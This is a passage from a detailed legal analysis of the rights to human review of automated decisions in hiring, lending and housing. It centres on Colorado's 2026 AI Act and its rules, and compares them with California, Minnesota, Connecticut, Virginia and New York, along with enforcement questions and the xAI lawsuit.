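At 2%, the lender needs less than one full-time reviewer and spends $60,000 a year, or 75 cents per refused application. At 20%, it needs about six reviewers and spends $600,000. A lender of this size would find it hard to argue that either amount is commercially unreasonable.

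The table leaves out the cost of setting up the process. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, told the department in September that its members might have only two months to prepare once the requirements were settled, which it said was too short to build the required systems. It listed what a review process would need, including qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and tracking. The short timeline is a good reason for patience in early 2027, but a weaker reason to refuse reviews in 2029, when the lender will have had two years to train people. SIFMA asked that companies be free to use one central process for intake and review instead of a separate channel for each product, which would also cut the cost without taking anything from borrowers.

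The lender has a better argument about small loans. Reviewing an application for a store card with a $400 limit costs $37.50, which could easily be more than the store earns from the card in a year. If commercial reasonableness is judged separately for each application, the lender could refuse nearly every review of a small loan, which would deny review to people who borrow small amounts because they have little money. It is better to consider the cost of the whole review process, which the lender can afford because so few people ask for a review. Banks already spread many costs across their customers, such as the cost of answering complaints.

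Ten hours of reading is a nuisance for the small employer, but it would take about as long as interviewing the ten finalists, so the firm should do the reviews. At the other extreme, 498 hours is more than twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, and no firm of twelve people could reasonably finish that within the 45 days the adopted rules allow for each review.

The middle case, with 398 requests and 100 hours of work, is the difficult one. The words "to the extent" suggest that a deployer that can't review everyone should still review as many people as it reasonably can. The employer might begin with applicants who identify a specific mistake, such as a missing job or a wrong date, since those reviews are the most likely to change something. It should not begin with the applicants the software scored highest, because the scores being reviewed would then determine who gets a review.

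The ban on AI assistance that Staney reports raises all of these figures. If software could compare each résumé with the extracted data, a reviewer might need five minutes instead of fifteen, and the employer could handle 398 requests in about 33 hours. The department adopted the ban to protect the quality of reviews, but the ban also gives deployers a stronger reason to say they cannot afford to provide reviews.

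### The dispute over the limit

The best argument for limiting the right to human review is its breadth. It applies to mortgages and store cards, and to national banks and three-person charities. No single fixed duty could suit all of them, and an absolute duty could have bad effects. For example, an employer that had to reread any of 2,000 applications on demand might stop accepting applications after the first hundred, or hire a relative of the owner. Either would be worse for a qualified applicant without connections than being ranked by decent software.

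Business groups also fear costs that no one has measured. Crenshaw complained in October that the department had published no quantitative analysis of the rules' cost to businesses, and asked it to produce one and use it to set the final scope of the obligations. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), a law firm's update for companies, warned in its title of "more operational work than the statutes suggest". The request was fair, but the cost depends mainly on how many people ask for review, which the department could only have guessed before the right existed.

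The opposite fear is that deployers will invoke this limit so often that the right means little. The deployer decides for itself whether a review is commercially reasonable, and it saves money by deciding that it is not. The statute does not expressly require it to give the applicant a reason. The word "commercially" also emphasizes the deployer's costs, although the applicant may have much more at stake. For example, a review that costs a landlord $50 could save a tenant from losing her home.

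The limit may also deny review to the people who need it most. Employers adopt scoring software because they receive more applications than they can read. If the number of applications were a good reason to refuse review, the employers that relied most on software would have the weakest duty to provide it. Jobs that require few qualifications often attract hundreds of applicants, and each hire is worth less to the employer than a senior one. A company could then refuse a warehouse applicant a review that it would give a candidate for finance director.

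How far this happens depends largely on whether the attorney general accepts actual requests or possible requests as the measure of the burden. The small employer in the example had 2,000 applicants but may have had only 40 requests, and only the requests took time to review. Most deployers will have to provide reviews in most cases if they must justify a refusal by the requests they received, but if they can count everyone who might have asked, the right will be close to worthless in any large applicant pool.

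A deployer that refuses should therefore write down how many requests it received, how long a review takes and who was available to do the work, because the attorney general could later ask it to justify the refusal. If the small employer refuses 40 people a review and records only that it had 2,000 applicants, it has no record of the staff time the reviews would have taken.

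## How California and other states handle human review

A large landlord in Denver that uses software to help reject applicants must offer them human review to the extent commercially reasonable. In Los Angeles, a large landlord must either let applicants opt out of the software beforehand or let them appeal to a person afterwards, so a landlord that offers the opt-out does not have to offer an appeal.

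California's rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator. Its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) include an article on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and businesses must comply with that article from 1 January 2027. The regulations implement the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law, under which job applicants and tenants count as consumers.

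### Which systems and businesses California covers

Technology is ADMT in California only if it processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. "Substantially replace" means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's part in the decision to count as human involvement, that person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
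- review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A leasing manager meets this test if she reads each application and the pay slips, understands what the score measures and can overrule it. The software then does not count as ADMT, so under these rules the company owes its applicants no advance notice, opt-out, appeal or explanation of the score. A leasing clerk who clicks "confirm" on every refusal the software proposes does not meet the test.

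The agency's original definition of ADMT was broader. In the *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), it also included technology that substantially facilitated a human's decision, which could have covered a ranking that a manager relied heavily on. The agency changed the definition after public comments and adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. California's Office of Administrative Law approved them that September.

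The narrower definition usefully gives a business an incentive to have a competent person review every case, including those of people who would never appeal. But the business judges whether its own staff meet the test, and the rules contain no presumption against it like the one Colorado's attorney general adopted. A rejected tenant who receives no notice cannot tell whether a manager studied her file or the company merely believes that one did.

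The rules also apply only to businesses that the CCPA covers. Zweifel-Keegan lists three thresholds, and a company that is below all of them is exempt:

- annual gross revenue of about $28 million (the state has not yet published the exact figure for 2027);
- handling the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year; or
- earning more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

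An employer with twelve staff and 2,000 applications would have to review at least some rejections in Colorado, but would almost certainly not have to review any in California. Most food banks and all county benefits offices would also have no duty to review decisions in California, because its regulations class government entities and many nonprofits as "nonbusinesses".

California calls a consequential decision a "significant decision" and defines it as one that results in the provision or denial of financial services, housing, education, work or health care. The list omits insurance and public benefits. The work category is wider than Colorado's because it includes independent contracting, so a company that lets software choose among freelance designers is making significant decisions. The definition covers prices less well. If a lender's software approves a loan and then sets a very high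 interest rate, the borrower can argue that both steps belong to one decision to provide credit, but the lender will answer that it did not deny her anything.

### Opt-out or appeal

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must notify people before it collects the information that the software will process. In the notice, the business must explain the software's specific purpose, the kind of output it produces and how the business uses that output. The business must also explain how people can opt out and how it will decide about them if they do.

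Suppose a property company in Los Angeles lets software accept or refuse rental applicants without human involvement. An applicant can opt out by following the "Opt-out of Automated Decisionmaking Technology" link in the company's notice. The company may not make her create an account or verify her identity first. Once she opts out, it must not run her application through the software, and it must wait at least twelve months before asking her to reconsider.

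The company then has to decide about her in some other way. A decision by technology without human involvement would itself be a use of ADMT, so the alternative normally needs a person who meets the three-part test. The company might argue that it can use the same software if a manager properly analyzes the score, because the software would no longer be replacing a human decision. That would not help an applicant who wanted to avoid the score altogether.

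If she opts out after the software has started processing her application, the company has up to 15 business days to stop using it on her data. The regulations do not require the company to reopen a decision it has already made, so opting out after a refusal is of little use.

Under California's human appeal exception, a business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Its notice must then explain how to appeal instead of how to opt out. The business chooses between the two when it designs its process, before anyone applies. If a property company chooses the opt-out, an applicant it rejects cannot demand human review, however strong her evidence.

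Most businesses will probably find it cheaper to offer an appeal than an opt-out. Suppose the property company receives 10,000 applications a year and its software refuses 3,000 of them. If 5% of all applicants opt out, its staff must decide 500 cases, many of which the software would have approved. If the company instead offers an appeal and 5% of refused applicants use it, its staff must review only 150 cases.

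An applicant who opts out can get a decision from someone who has never seen the software's score, but she has to opt out before she knows whether the software would have helped or hurt her. With an appeal, she can wait for the result and respond to it, but the reviewer starts out knowing that she was refused.

### What a California appeal must include

To use the exception, the business must designate a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output and can change the decision. The reviewer must analyze the output and "any other information that is relevant to change the significant decision", and must consider whatever the person submits. These requirements closely resemble the test for human involvement, except that the review happens after the decision.

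California's right to submit evidence is clearer than Colorado's, because the Colorado statute does not mention new evidence. A California tenant who attaches a letter clearing her of a noise complaint can insist that the reviewer read it. In other ways the California standard is weaker. It does not require training or primary evidence, prohibit the reviewer from defaulting to the AI's output, or prevent the person who made the original decision from hearing the appeal.

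The wording also leaves some doubt about which evidence the reviewer must analyze. The reviewer must analyze any relevant information, but under the next sentence "may consider any other sources of information". A landlord could cite "may" to defend a reviewer who read the score and the tenant's letter but never opened the rent ledger. The better reading is that the ledger is relevant information, so the reviewer must analyze it.

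The business must confirm receipt of an appeal within 10 business days and respond within 45 calendar days. It can take another 45 days if it explains why. A tenant who appeals on 22 February 2027 could therefore wait until 23 May for an answer. The agency did not specify what the answer must contain. A business that refuses to correct someone's data must explain the basis for its refusal, but the article on ADMT does not require an explanation when an appeal fails.

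California does not limit human review to what is commercially reasonable, as Colorado does. A business that relies on the appeal exception must hear every appeal from a person whose identity it can verify, however many there are. This is fair enough, since the business could have offered the opt-out instead. The exception also depends on the quality of the appeal process. If the property company sends appeals to a help desk that cannot change decisions, it doesn't qualify for the exception and has wrongly withheld the opt-out from all of its applicants, including those who never appealed.

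A refused applicant may still miss the chance to appeal, because California requires no notice after the decision. She has to remember the earlier notice or find it again. She can separately request information about the decision, and the business must then explain the software's logic and its own use of the output. The explanation may include her score and the parameters behind it, but the business can leave out trade secrets.

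### Exceptions for hiring, admissions and work allocation

A business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for some of the most common uses of ADMT. One exception covers hiring and admission to an educational program. It applies if the business uses the software solely to assess a person's ability to perform at work or in the program, and if the software "works for the business's purpose" and does not unlawfully discriminate. Another exception covers allocating work and setting pay, if the software meets those same two conditions on effectiveness and discrimination.

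A warehouse can therefore let software assign shifts and calculate bonuses without offering its workers an appeal, but it cannot use this exception for promotions, demotions, suspensions or dismissals. In education, the exception covers admitting students but not awarding degrees or expelling students. If plagiarism software suspends a student without human involvement, the student should have an opt-out or an appeal, as long as the school is a business under the CCPA.

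The word "solely" limits the hiring exception. The agency defined "performance at work" to exclude union membership, off-duty location and interest in other job opportunities. If an employer's software lowers an applicant's score because he has held four jobs in five years and so seems likely to quit soon, it is assessing something besides his ability to do the job. The employer would probably lose the exception and have to offer an opt-out or an appeal.

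The condition that the software "works" is much vaguer. The California Privacy Protection Agency set no error rate and did not require an independent test. It had planned to make businesses identify certain evaluations of their ADMT in their risk assessments, which are internal reports on the dangers of processing personal data, but it deleted that requirement. Businesses now "may consider" policies and training to ensure that the software works and does not discriminate. Employers have separate duties on discrimination. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers, notes that California's civil rights regulations on automated systems in employment have applied since October 2025.

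Many hiring tools are meant to assess ability, so this exception removes the appeal where a large share of rejected applicants would want it. The notice must name the exception, so applicants can at least see why they have no appeal. A business that relies on the exception must still answer requests for access.

### One applicant in both states

Suppose the payroll applicant lives in Sacramento and the CCPA covers the employer because its annual revenue is $50 million. Everything else is the same, including the missed page and the score of 41.

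The recruiter has authority but has analyzed nothing besides the scores, so the recruiter's role does not count as human involvement and the software is automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). Because hiring is a significant decision, the employer owes the applicant the advance notice and, if she asks, an explanation of how the software processed her information. A good explanation would tell her that the software found no payroll experience, and she could then use California's general right to correction to fix the record.

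But if the software assessed only her ability to do payroll work, the employer can rely on the hiring exception, and nobody has to reread her résumé or reconsider the rejection. She could object that the software does not work for the employer's purpose because it skips pages, but one mistake is weak evidence. To argue this well, she would need to know how often the software misreads résumés, and only the employer or its vendor could find that out.

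In Colorado, the same facts give her a right to human review. Small changes in the facts can reverse the results or make them the same:

| Change in the facts | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| None | Human review | An explanation and correction, but no appeal |
| The score also predicts whether she will quit | Human review | An opt-out or an appeal, as the employer chooses |
| The recruiter reads every résumé in full and takes notes | Probably no review | No rights under the ADMT rules |
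| The employer has twelve staff and modest revenue | Human review, if commercially reasonable | No rights under the ADMT rules |
| She applies for freelance work | No review | An explanation, but no appeal |

The third row shows that the two states' rules are more alike than their definitions suggest. An employer in California would show human involvement with much the same evidence that would rebut Colorado's presumption of material influence, though only Colorado presumes that the score mattered.

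### California's laws and bills on dismissal and appeal

California's legislature has tried to require a human check in dismissals even if the worker doesn't ask for one. Its *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, passed both houses in September 2025, but the governor vetoed it. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), the bill would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers.

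Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. According to HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, he complained that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also objected that its restrictions were too broad. The veto stood, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, later introduced a successor.

Newsom signed that successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. It applies from 1 July 2027, according to the California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026). Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). California's labor federation sponsored the bill, and the state's Chamber of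 Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

Suppose a delivery company's software flags a driver for dismissal because her deliveries are 20% slower than her colleagues'. Her manager would have to look for evidence other than the software's figure to support the dismissal. An earlier version of the bill, described in a legislative analysis also titled *SB 947*, required an independent investigation and listed possible evidence, including personnel files, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. A manager who asked other employees might learn that the driver had the hilliest route, which could explain her slower deliveries.

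A worker would not have to request this check, which is its main advantage over an appeal, and it would happen before she loses her wages. Workers would also have the right to know that an employer used AI to discipline or fire them and could ask for the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, an article that McNerney's office reposted.

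A manager who satisfies SB 947 by understanding the software's output, analyzing it with other evidence and having authority over the dismissal probably also meets the privacy rules' test of human involvement. The software then no longer counts as ADMT for that decision, so the driver loses the opt-out or appeal that the privacy rules would have given her. She gets a human review before the dismissal but has no right to another afterwards. SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't help job applicants rejected by software.

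AB 1018, a broader California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required deployers to give people certain disclosures after an adverse outcome and an opportunity to appeal it. The bill's definition of an adverse outcome closely followed Colorado's, including the comparison with people who are "similarly situated", according to CalMatters' bill-tracking page *AB 1018* (2026).

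Early versions of the bill also included an opt-out, third-party audits and evaluations of how well each system performed. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), a notice from a business group in Orange County, reported in August that legislators had revived the bill and substantially narrowed it. By 28 August, legislators had removed all three provisions but kept the appeal. Colorado's legislators similarly dropped impact assessments in May and kept human review.

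AB 1018 appears to have died at the end of the session, so Bauer-Kahan would need a new bill to try again. Its last recorded step was on 30 August, when the Senate ordered it to a third reading, and the session ended the next day. The law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) does not include it among the key bills that passed.

### Minnesota's right to question a profile

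Minnesota had a right to challenge automated decisions before Colorado's or California's could take effect. Its privacy statute has applied since 31 July 2025, though colleges and universities regulated by the state's Office of Higher Education have until July 2029 to comply. The statute covers profiling, which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as a broadly defined term for automated processing.

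Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Consumer Personal Data Rights*, if a business has profiled someone to help make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, that person can question the result and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the business must also tell the person what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in the future. The person can review the data and, if the decision was based on inaccurate data, have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

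Minnesota's statute lets people opt out of profiling only when it is used for "automated decisions", but the word "automated" does not appear in the right to question a result. A landlord in Minneapolis can therefore owe a tenant an explanation even if a manager approves every refusal. On this point the statute is closer to Colorado's than to California's.

Advice about what to do differently is more useful than anything Colorado or California clearly requires. A refused tenant might learn that the software would have accepted her if she had gone twelve months without a late payment. If her last late payment was fourteen months ago, she knows the landlord's record is wrong, and if it was ten months ago, she knows to apply again in two months.

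Minnesota's re-evaluation is weaker because the law does not require a human to do it. A landlord that had wrongly counted two noise complaints against a tenant could delete them, rerun the software and refuse her on the new score without anyone considering her long record of paying rent.

In Minnesota, the right to a re-evaluation also depends on an error in the data. A tenant whose record is accurate can ask why the software predicted that she would stop paying, but she cannot demand a new decision just because the prediction is unreasonable. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office offers a template letter in which people "contest and request review of the outcome", but a business could respond with only an explanation unless the sender had identified inaccurate data.

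The statute provides an "appeal" only against a company's refusal to act on a request. If a landlord ignores a tenant's question about her score, she can appeal to the landlord itself, which has 45 days to answer and can take 60 more. If it still refuses, it must give her written reasons and tell her how to complain to the attorney general.

Minnesota's right may not help job applicants. *New Minnesota law creates stronger privacy protections for residents* (2025), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes the statute's sponsor describing the right as covering decisions "affecting our access to jobs, housing, education". But according to the National Law Review, the definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context, which probably includes applying for a job. An applicant could argue that the exclusion was meant for people who already have jobs,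 since otherwise the sponsor's mention of jobs would mean very little, but an employer would have the stronger argument from the text.

### Connecticut, Virginia and New York

Connecticut adopted part of Minnesota's approach when it amended its privacy law in 2025. From July 2026, people can question the result of profiling behind an important automated decision, learn the reason and see the data, where feasible. They can have the decision re-evaluated with corrected data only if it concerned housing, so a refused borrower can get an explanation but not a re-evaluation. As in Minnesota, a computer can do the re-evaluation.

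Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed two more laws on 27 May 2026, according to LexBlog, which reports that SB 4 amends the privacy law again and creates a register of data brokers. SB 5 covers AI more widely. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* explains that it applies to employees and job applicants in the state, and describes it as less broad than Colorado's law.

Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, write that the employment rules in Connecticut's SB 5 require transparency and disclosure but not risk assessments or internal governance. The rules apply to systems that employers deploy on or after 1 October 2027. Applicants can expect to learn that an employer used software in a decision, but disclosure does not oblige the employer to have a person review it.

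Connecticut's legislators considered going further in a separate bill of the same year, SB 435, which would have required employers to tell applicants and employees about "the availability of human review" before a decision (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Applicants would have learned of the right while they could still plan to use it. Colorado does not require the notice given before a decision to mention review.

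In early 2025, Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a bill similar to Colorado's 2024 Act. It required appeals to allow for human review if technically feasible but, like Colorado's Act, did not define what the reviewer had to do. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, arguing that it would burden the AI industry, especially smaller companies.

One of New York's pending bills, the New York AI Act (Senate Bill 1169), would give individuals both of the options that California lets businesses choose between. People could opt out beforehand and have a human decide, or let the system decide and still be able to contest the decision and get meaningful human review. This would be the strongest of these designs for applicants and probably the most expensive for deployers, which would need staff for both processes. The legislature's two-year term ends with 2026, so supporters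 will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then.

### The designs compared

| Law or bill | Trigger | Who chooses human review | Reviewer's powers | Main exceptions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2026 Act | Software materially influences a consequential decision with an adverse outcome | The person, by asking | Approve, modify or override | Commercial reasonableness; most insurers and health providers | Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 |
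| California, ADMT regulations | Software makes a significant decision without human involvement | The business, which can offer an opt-out instead | Overturn the decision | Small businesses; hiring and admissions based on ability; work allocation and pay | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss | Nobody; the check is compulsory | Corroborate the decision with other information | Hiring | Signed; applies from 1 July 2027 |
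| California, AB 1018 | Software makes or assists a consequential decision with an adverse outcome | The person, by appealing | An appeal of the outcome | Technologies such as spreadsheets and spam filters | Apparently died on 31 August 2026 |
| Minnesota, privacy law | Profiling contributes to an important decision | The business; re-evaluation need not involve a human | None required | Probably job applicants; no re-evaluation if the data were accurate | In force since 31 July 2025 |
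| Connecticut, privacy law | Profiling contributes to an important automated decision | The business; re-evaluation need not involve a human | None required | No re-evaluation outside housing | In force since July 2026 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | An employer uses automated technology in an employment decision | The employer; the duties concern disclosure | None required | Systems deployed before 1 October 2027 | Signed in May 2026 |
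| Virginia, HB 2094 | High-risk AI contributes to an adverse consequential decision | The person, by appealing | Undefined | Technical feasibility | Vetoed in March 2025 |
| New York, S 1169 | High-risk AI is used for a consequential decision | The person, before or after the decision | Meaningful human review | Still open to amendment | Pending; lapses at the end of 2026 |

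## Who enforces the right, and the lawsuit over Colorado's law

Suppose the payroll applicant in Denver asks for human review on 22 February 2027 and hears nothing. By 8 April, the employer has missed the deadlines for confirming her request and for finishing the review. She cannot sue the employer under the 2026 Act, because only Colorado's attorney general can enforce it. She can complain to that office instead.

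### Complaining to the attorney general

The Colorado Attorney General takes complaints online. An applicant whose employer ignored her request for review has a simple case to present, because she can send the rejection, the request and proof of the date she sent it.

A sham review is harder to expose, because the applicant may have only a letter confirming the decision. Her best evidence may be a mistake that the review failed to correct. If the employer still claims that she has no payroll experience after she sent in the missing page, the reviewer probably didn't read that page. The attorney general, unlike the applicant, can demand the employer's records of the review.

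The attorney general represents the state and doesn't have to pursue every complaint. The office is more likely to act if forty tenants complain about the same landlord than if one does. If the office declines, a tenant can't take the complaint to a district attorney. District attorneys can normally enforce Colorado's consumer protection act, but the General Assembly barred them from enforcing this part.

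### The sixty days to cure

Before suing a deployer, the attorney general must send it a notice of violation if the office thinks the violation can be cured. The deployer then has 60 days to cure it. If the payroll employer receives its notice on 1 June 2027, it has until 31 July, 208 days after it rejected the applicant. It could review her résumé in July and agree that she deserved an interview, but by then it may have given the job to somebody else.

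The General Assembly did not define a cure, so the attorney general must decide whether such a late review counts. The office could also conclude that no cure is possible once the job is gone, and sue without waiting. A tenant still in her apartment is better off, because a proper review within the 60 days could save her lease.

The cure period makes sense for a dental practice that misunderstood a new law. It will also get some people a review sooner than a lawsuit would. But it gives a less scrupulous deployer a reason to ignore requests until it receives a notice, because the deployer can then complete the overdue reviews and pay nothing.

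The General Assembly limited that tactic by letting the attorney general skip the cure period if the office can demonstrate that a deployer violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. An employer that ignored three reminders from the applicant would struggle to argue that its violation was accidental.

Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the department to clarify that these words refer to "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance" and not to isolated errors. That is reasonable for "repeatedly". A lender that conducts 1,600 reviews a year will miss a few deadlines even if it tries hard, and it should probably get a chance to correct the errors. The request makes less sense for "knowingly", because a landlord who deliberately refuses one tenant a review has knowingly violated the Act, even if he treats his other tenants well.

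The cure provision expires on 1 January 2030. After that, the attorney general can sue without warning over a first, accidental violation, though the office can still send a letter beforehand.

### Penalties, staff and reports

A violation can cost a deployer up to $20,000. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* gives that figure for the 2024 Act. It should also apply to the 2026 Act, because violations of both are deceptive trade practices under the same consumer protection act. That act counts each affected consumer separately, so a landlord who ignored requests from forty people could face a penalty of $800,000.

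The applicant doesn't receive the penalty, but the attorney general can also ask a court to order the deployer to stop the violation and compensate the people it harmed. For someone who didn't get a review, an order requiring the deployer to conduct one would usually be the most useful.

The General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is two days of work a week, or about 830 hours a year. Spending half an hour on each of the large lender's 1,600 reviews would use nearly all of that time, leaving almost none for other companies. The department has other consumer protection staff, but it will probably have to choose a few prominent cases and hope that they prompt other deployers to comply.

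Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report to legislators each year on enforcement. The report must give the number of actions the office filed and completed, the cure periods it offered, the cure periods that deployers or developers missed, and the violations it thought could not be cured. The reporting duty is in the same subsection as the cure period and expires with it, so the Act requires only two reports, in January 2028 and January 2029.

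Neither report has to include the number of complaints, requests for review or reversed decisions. If the attorney general reports no lawsuits in 2028, legislators won't be able to tell whether deployers obeyed the Act or whether rejected applicants did not know they could complain.

### Lawsuits that people can still bring

The 2026 Act leaves existing claims in place, including those under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, product liability law and the consumer protection act. Complying with the 2026 Act is not a defense to these claims, nor is the fact that software made the decision.

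A 58-year-old applicant whose score fell because the software penalizes people who left school before 1990 could sue for age discrimination, whether or not the employer had offered a review. A discrimination claim wouldn't help the payroll applicant if the software just missed a page.

In such a case, the court must divide fault between the deployer and the developer. Suppose it awards the applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 40% at fault and the employer 60% at fault for ignoring a warning in the manual. The employer would owe $60,000 and the vendor $40,000. If the vendor were bankrupt, the applicant might never collect the vendor's $40,000, because the Act does not make each company liable for the whole amount unless existing law already does.

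A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for, and only if the tool materially influenced the decision. If an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants despite the developer's instructions not to, the employer alone will therefore usually be liable.

Developers and deployers cannot use a contract to shift the cost of their own discrimination to each other. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, advises companies to check their existing agreements for indemnity clauses that may become unenforceable. The ban exempts a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer misused the tool. It covers only discrimination claims, so a recruiting firm can still promise to pay any penalty its client owes for ignoring requests.

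A consumer protection claim is possible but difficult. If a landlord falsely advertises that "a manager reads every application," a rejected tenant could argue that the advertisement was deceptive under the older law. She would have to prove that it harmed her and that the practice significantly affected the public. The landlord would reply that she was really suing over a missing human review, and that only the attorney general can bring that claim.

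### Whether people should be able to sue over the review itself

The stronger rules that EPIC sought in October could not have given people a right to sue. The General Assembly had ruled that out, and only an amendment to the statute could change it.

Consumer advocates generally support private lawsuits because public offices have few staff and many duties. That argument is strong here, given the 0.4 of a position. The attorney general's priorities may also change after an election, and a person who could sue would not have to depend on the office.

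One argument for leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone is that the Act's terms are vague. Nobody yet knows what "commercially reasonable" means, and one office can develop a consistent answer more easily than dozens of judges can. Damages for a missed review are also hard to calculate, since the result might have been the same. Legislators can solve that problem by setting a fixed sum per violation, but small mistakes can then become ruinous when the class of plaintiffs is large. Illinois set fixed sums in its statute on fingerprints and face scans. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated it might owe more than $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingers, and the legislature reduced the potential damages in 2024.

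Colorado could avoid most of that danger by allowing a narrower kind of lawsuit, in which people could ask a court to order the review and make the deployer pay their legal fees, but could not seek damages. Few lawyers would build a business on such cases, but a tenant facing the loss of her home could get a hearing without waiting for the attorney general to act.

### The argument over a longer runway

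Businesses wanted more time before enforcement began. According to Crenshaw, the department's letter with its October draft said that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while companies came into compliance. He objected that this statement doesn't define those violations or bind the attorney general later. At the 26 October hearing, technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the short time for implementation, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

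The promise is even weaker than Crenshaw suggested. Attorney General Phil Weiser is term-limited and leaves office in mid-January 2027, so almost every decision about enforcing the Act will fall to a successor who didn't make the promise.

Crenshaw asked for a twelve-month delay and suggested a grace period as an alternative. If the department lacked the power to grant an extension, he wanted it to say so on the record and write the lenient policy into the rules, along with a procedure for notice and cure. This alternative was reasonable because a rule would bind the next attorney general until the office changed it.

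The General Assembly set the Act's start date of 1 January 2027, so a rule could not have postponed the Act itself. The Act does not make that date conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, although Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* describes it that way.

The department adopted the rules on 19 November, 43 days before that date, which left little time to build a system for tracking requests. But the requirements for a trained reviewer, primary evidence and authority to change the decision have been public since May. A deployer that had done nothing by January would have a good excuse for missing a deadline that first appeared in the rules, but not for having no reviewer.

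### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the 2024 Act on 9 April 2026, less than three months before deployers' duties were due to begin. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while a case continues. According to *Colorado's impending AI law thrown into more doubt by court ruling*, an unsigned summary of the case, xAI relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can interfere with trade between them. JURIST reports that the complaint also emphasized Weiser's own description of the statute as "really problematic". That was awkward for him, but an official's dislike of a law does not make it unconstitutional.

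The US Department of Justice joined the case about two weeks later. It objected that the statute "requires AI systems to incorporate discriminatory ideology", as quoted in the unsigned summary. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since President Trump's December 2025 executive order on such laws.

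Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved their agreement on 27 April without deciding whether the statute was constitutional. Under the order, Colorado could not investigate or penalize alleged violations that occurred up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

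Lawyers describe the order's reach differently. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the statute against xAI, while Bloomberg Government describes a pause that protected everyone. The difference mattered little because Weiser said, according to Lowenstein Sandler, that he would not enforce the 2024 Act that summer, and the General Assembly repealed it in May.

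### Whether the order protects deployers in 2027

The repeal did not end the lawsuit. The order gave xAI 28 days from the final adoption of Colorado's rules under the 2024 Act or its replacement to request its injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). If the rules were final when adopted on 19 November, xAI has until 17 December 2026. Otherwise, it may have longer. As of early December, it was unclear whether xAI had filed or still intended to.

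It is also unclear whether the pause covers the 2026 Act. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), an article about the new Act's rules, described enforcement as "currently suspended". But the Denver Gazette reported that the order covered alleged violations "of the 2024 law", and the law firm Baker McKenzie also links the ban on investigations to that law. On that wording, the order does not protect a deployer that violates the 2026 Act.

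A deployer could reply that the parties expected a replacement law, since the deadline for xAI's motion refers to one, and that the pause would be pointless if Colorado could escape it by passing a new law. This is a plausible reading of the agreement's purpose, but a court would probably want clearer wording before stopping a state from enforcing a statute that did not exist when the judge signed the order. The department's October letter also suggests that the department expected to enforce the Act, since it would not have needed to promise discretion if it could not enforce anything.

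The answer could decide whether the payroll applicant's complaint can lead to a penalty. If the pause carries over to the 2026 Act and covers every deployer, and the court rules on xAI's motion on 31 March 2027, the attorney general could not penalize violations before 15 April. Those would include the employer's failure to finish her review by 8 April, even though the employer would still have had a duty to review her case.

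Deployers would be unwise to rely on this. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the date for complying with the Act.

### Which arguments reach human review

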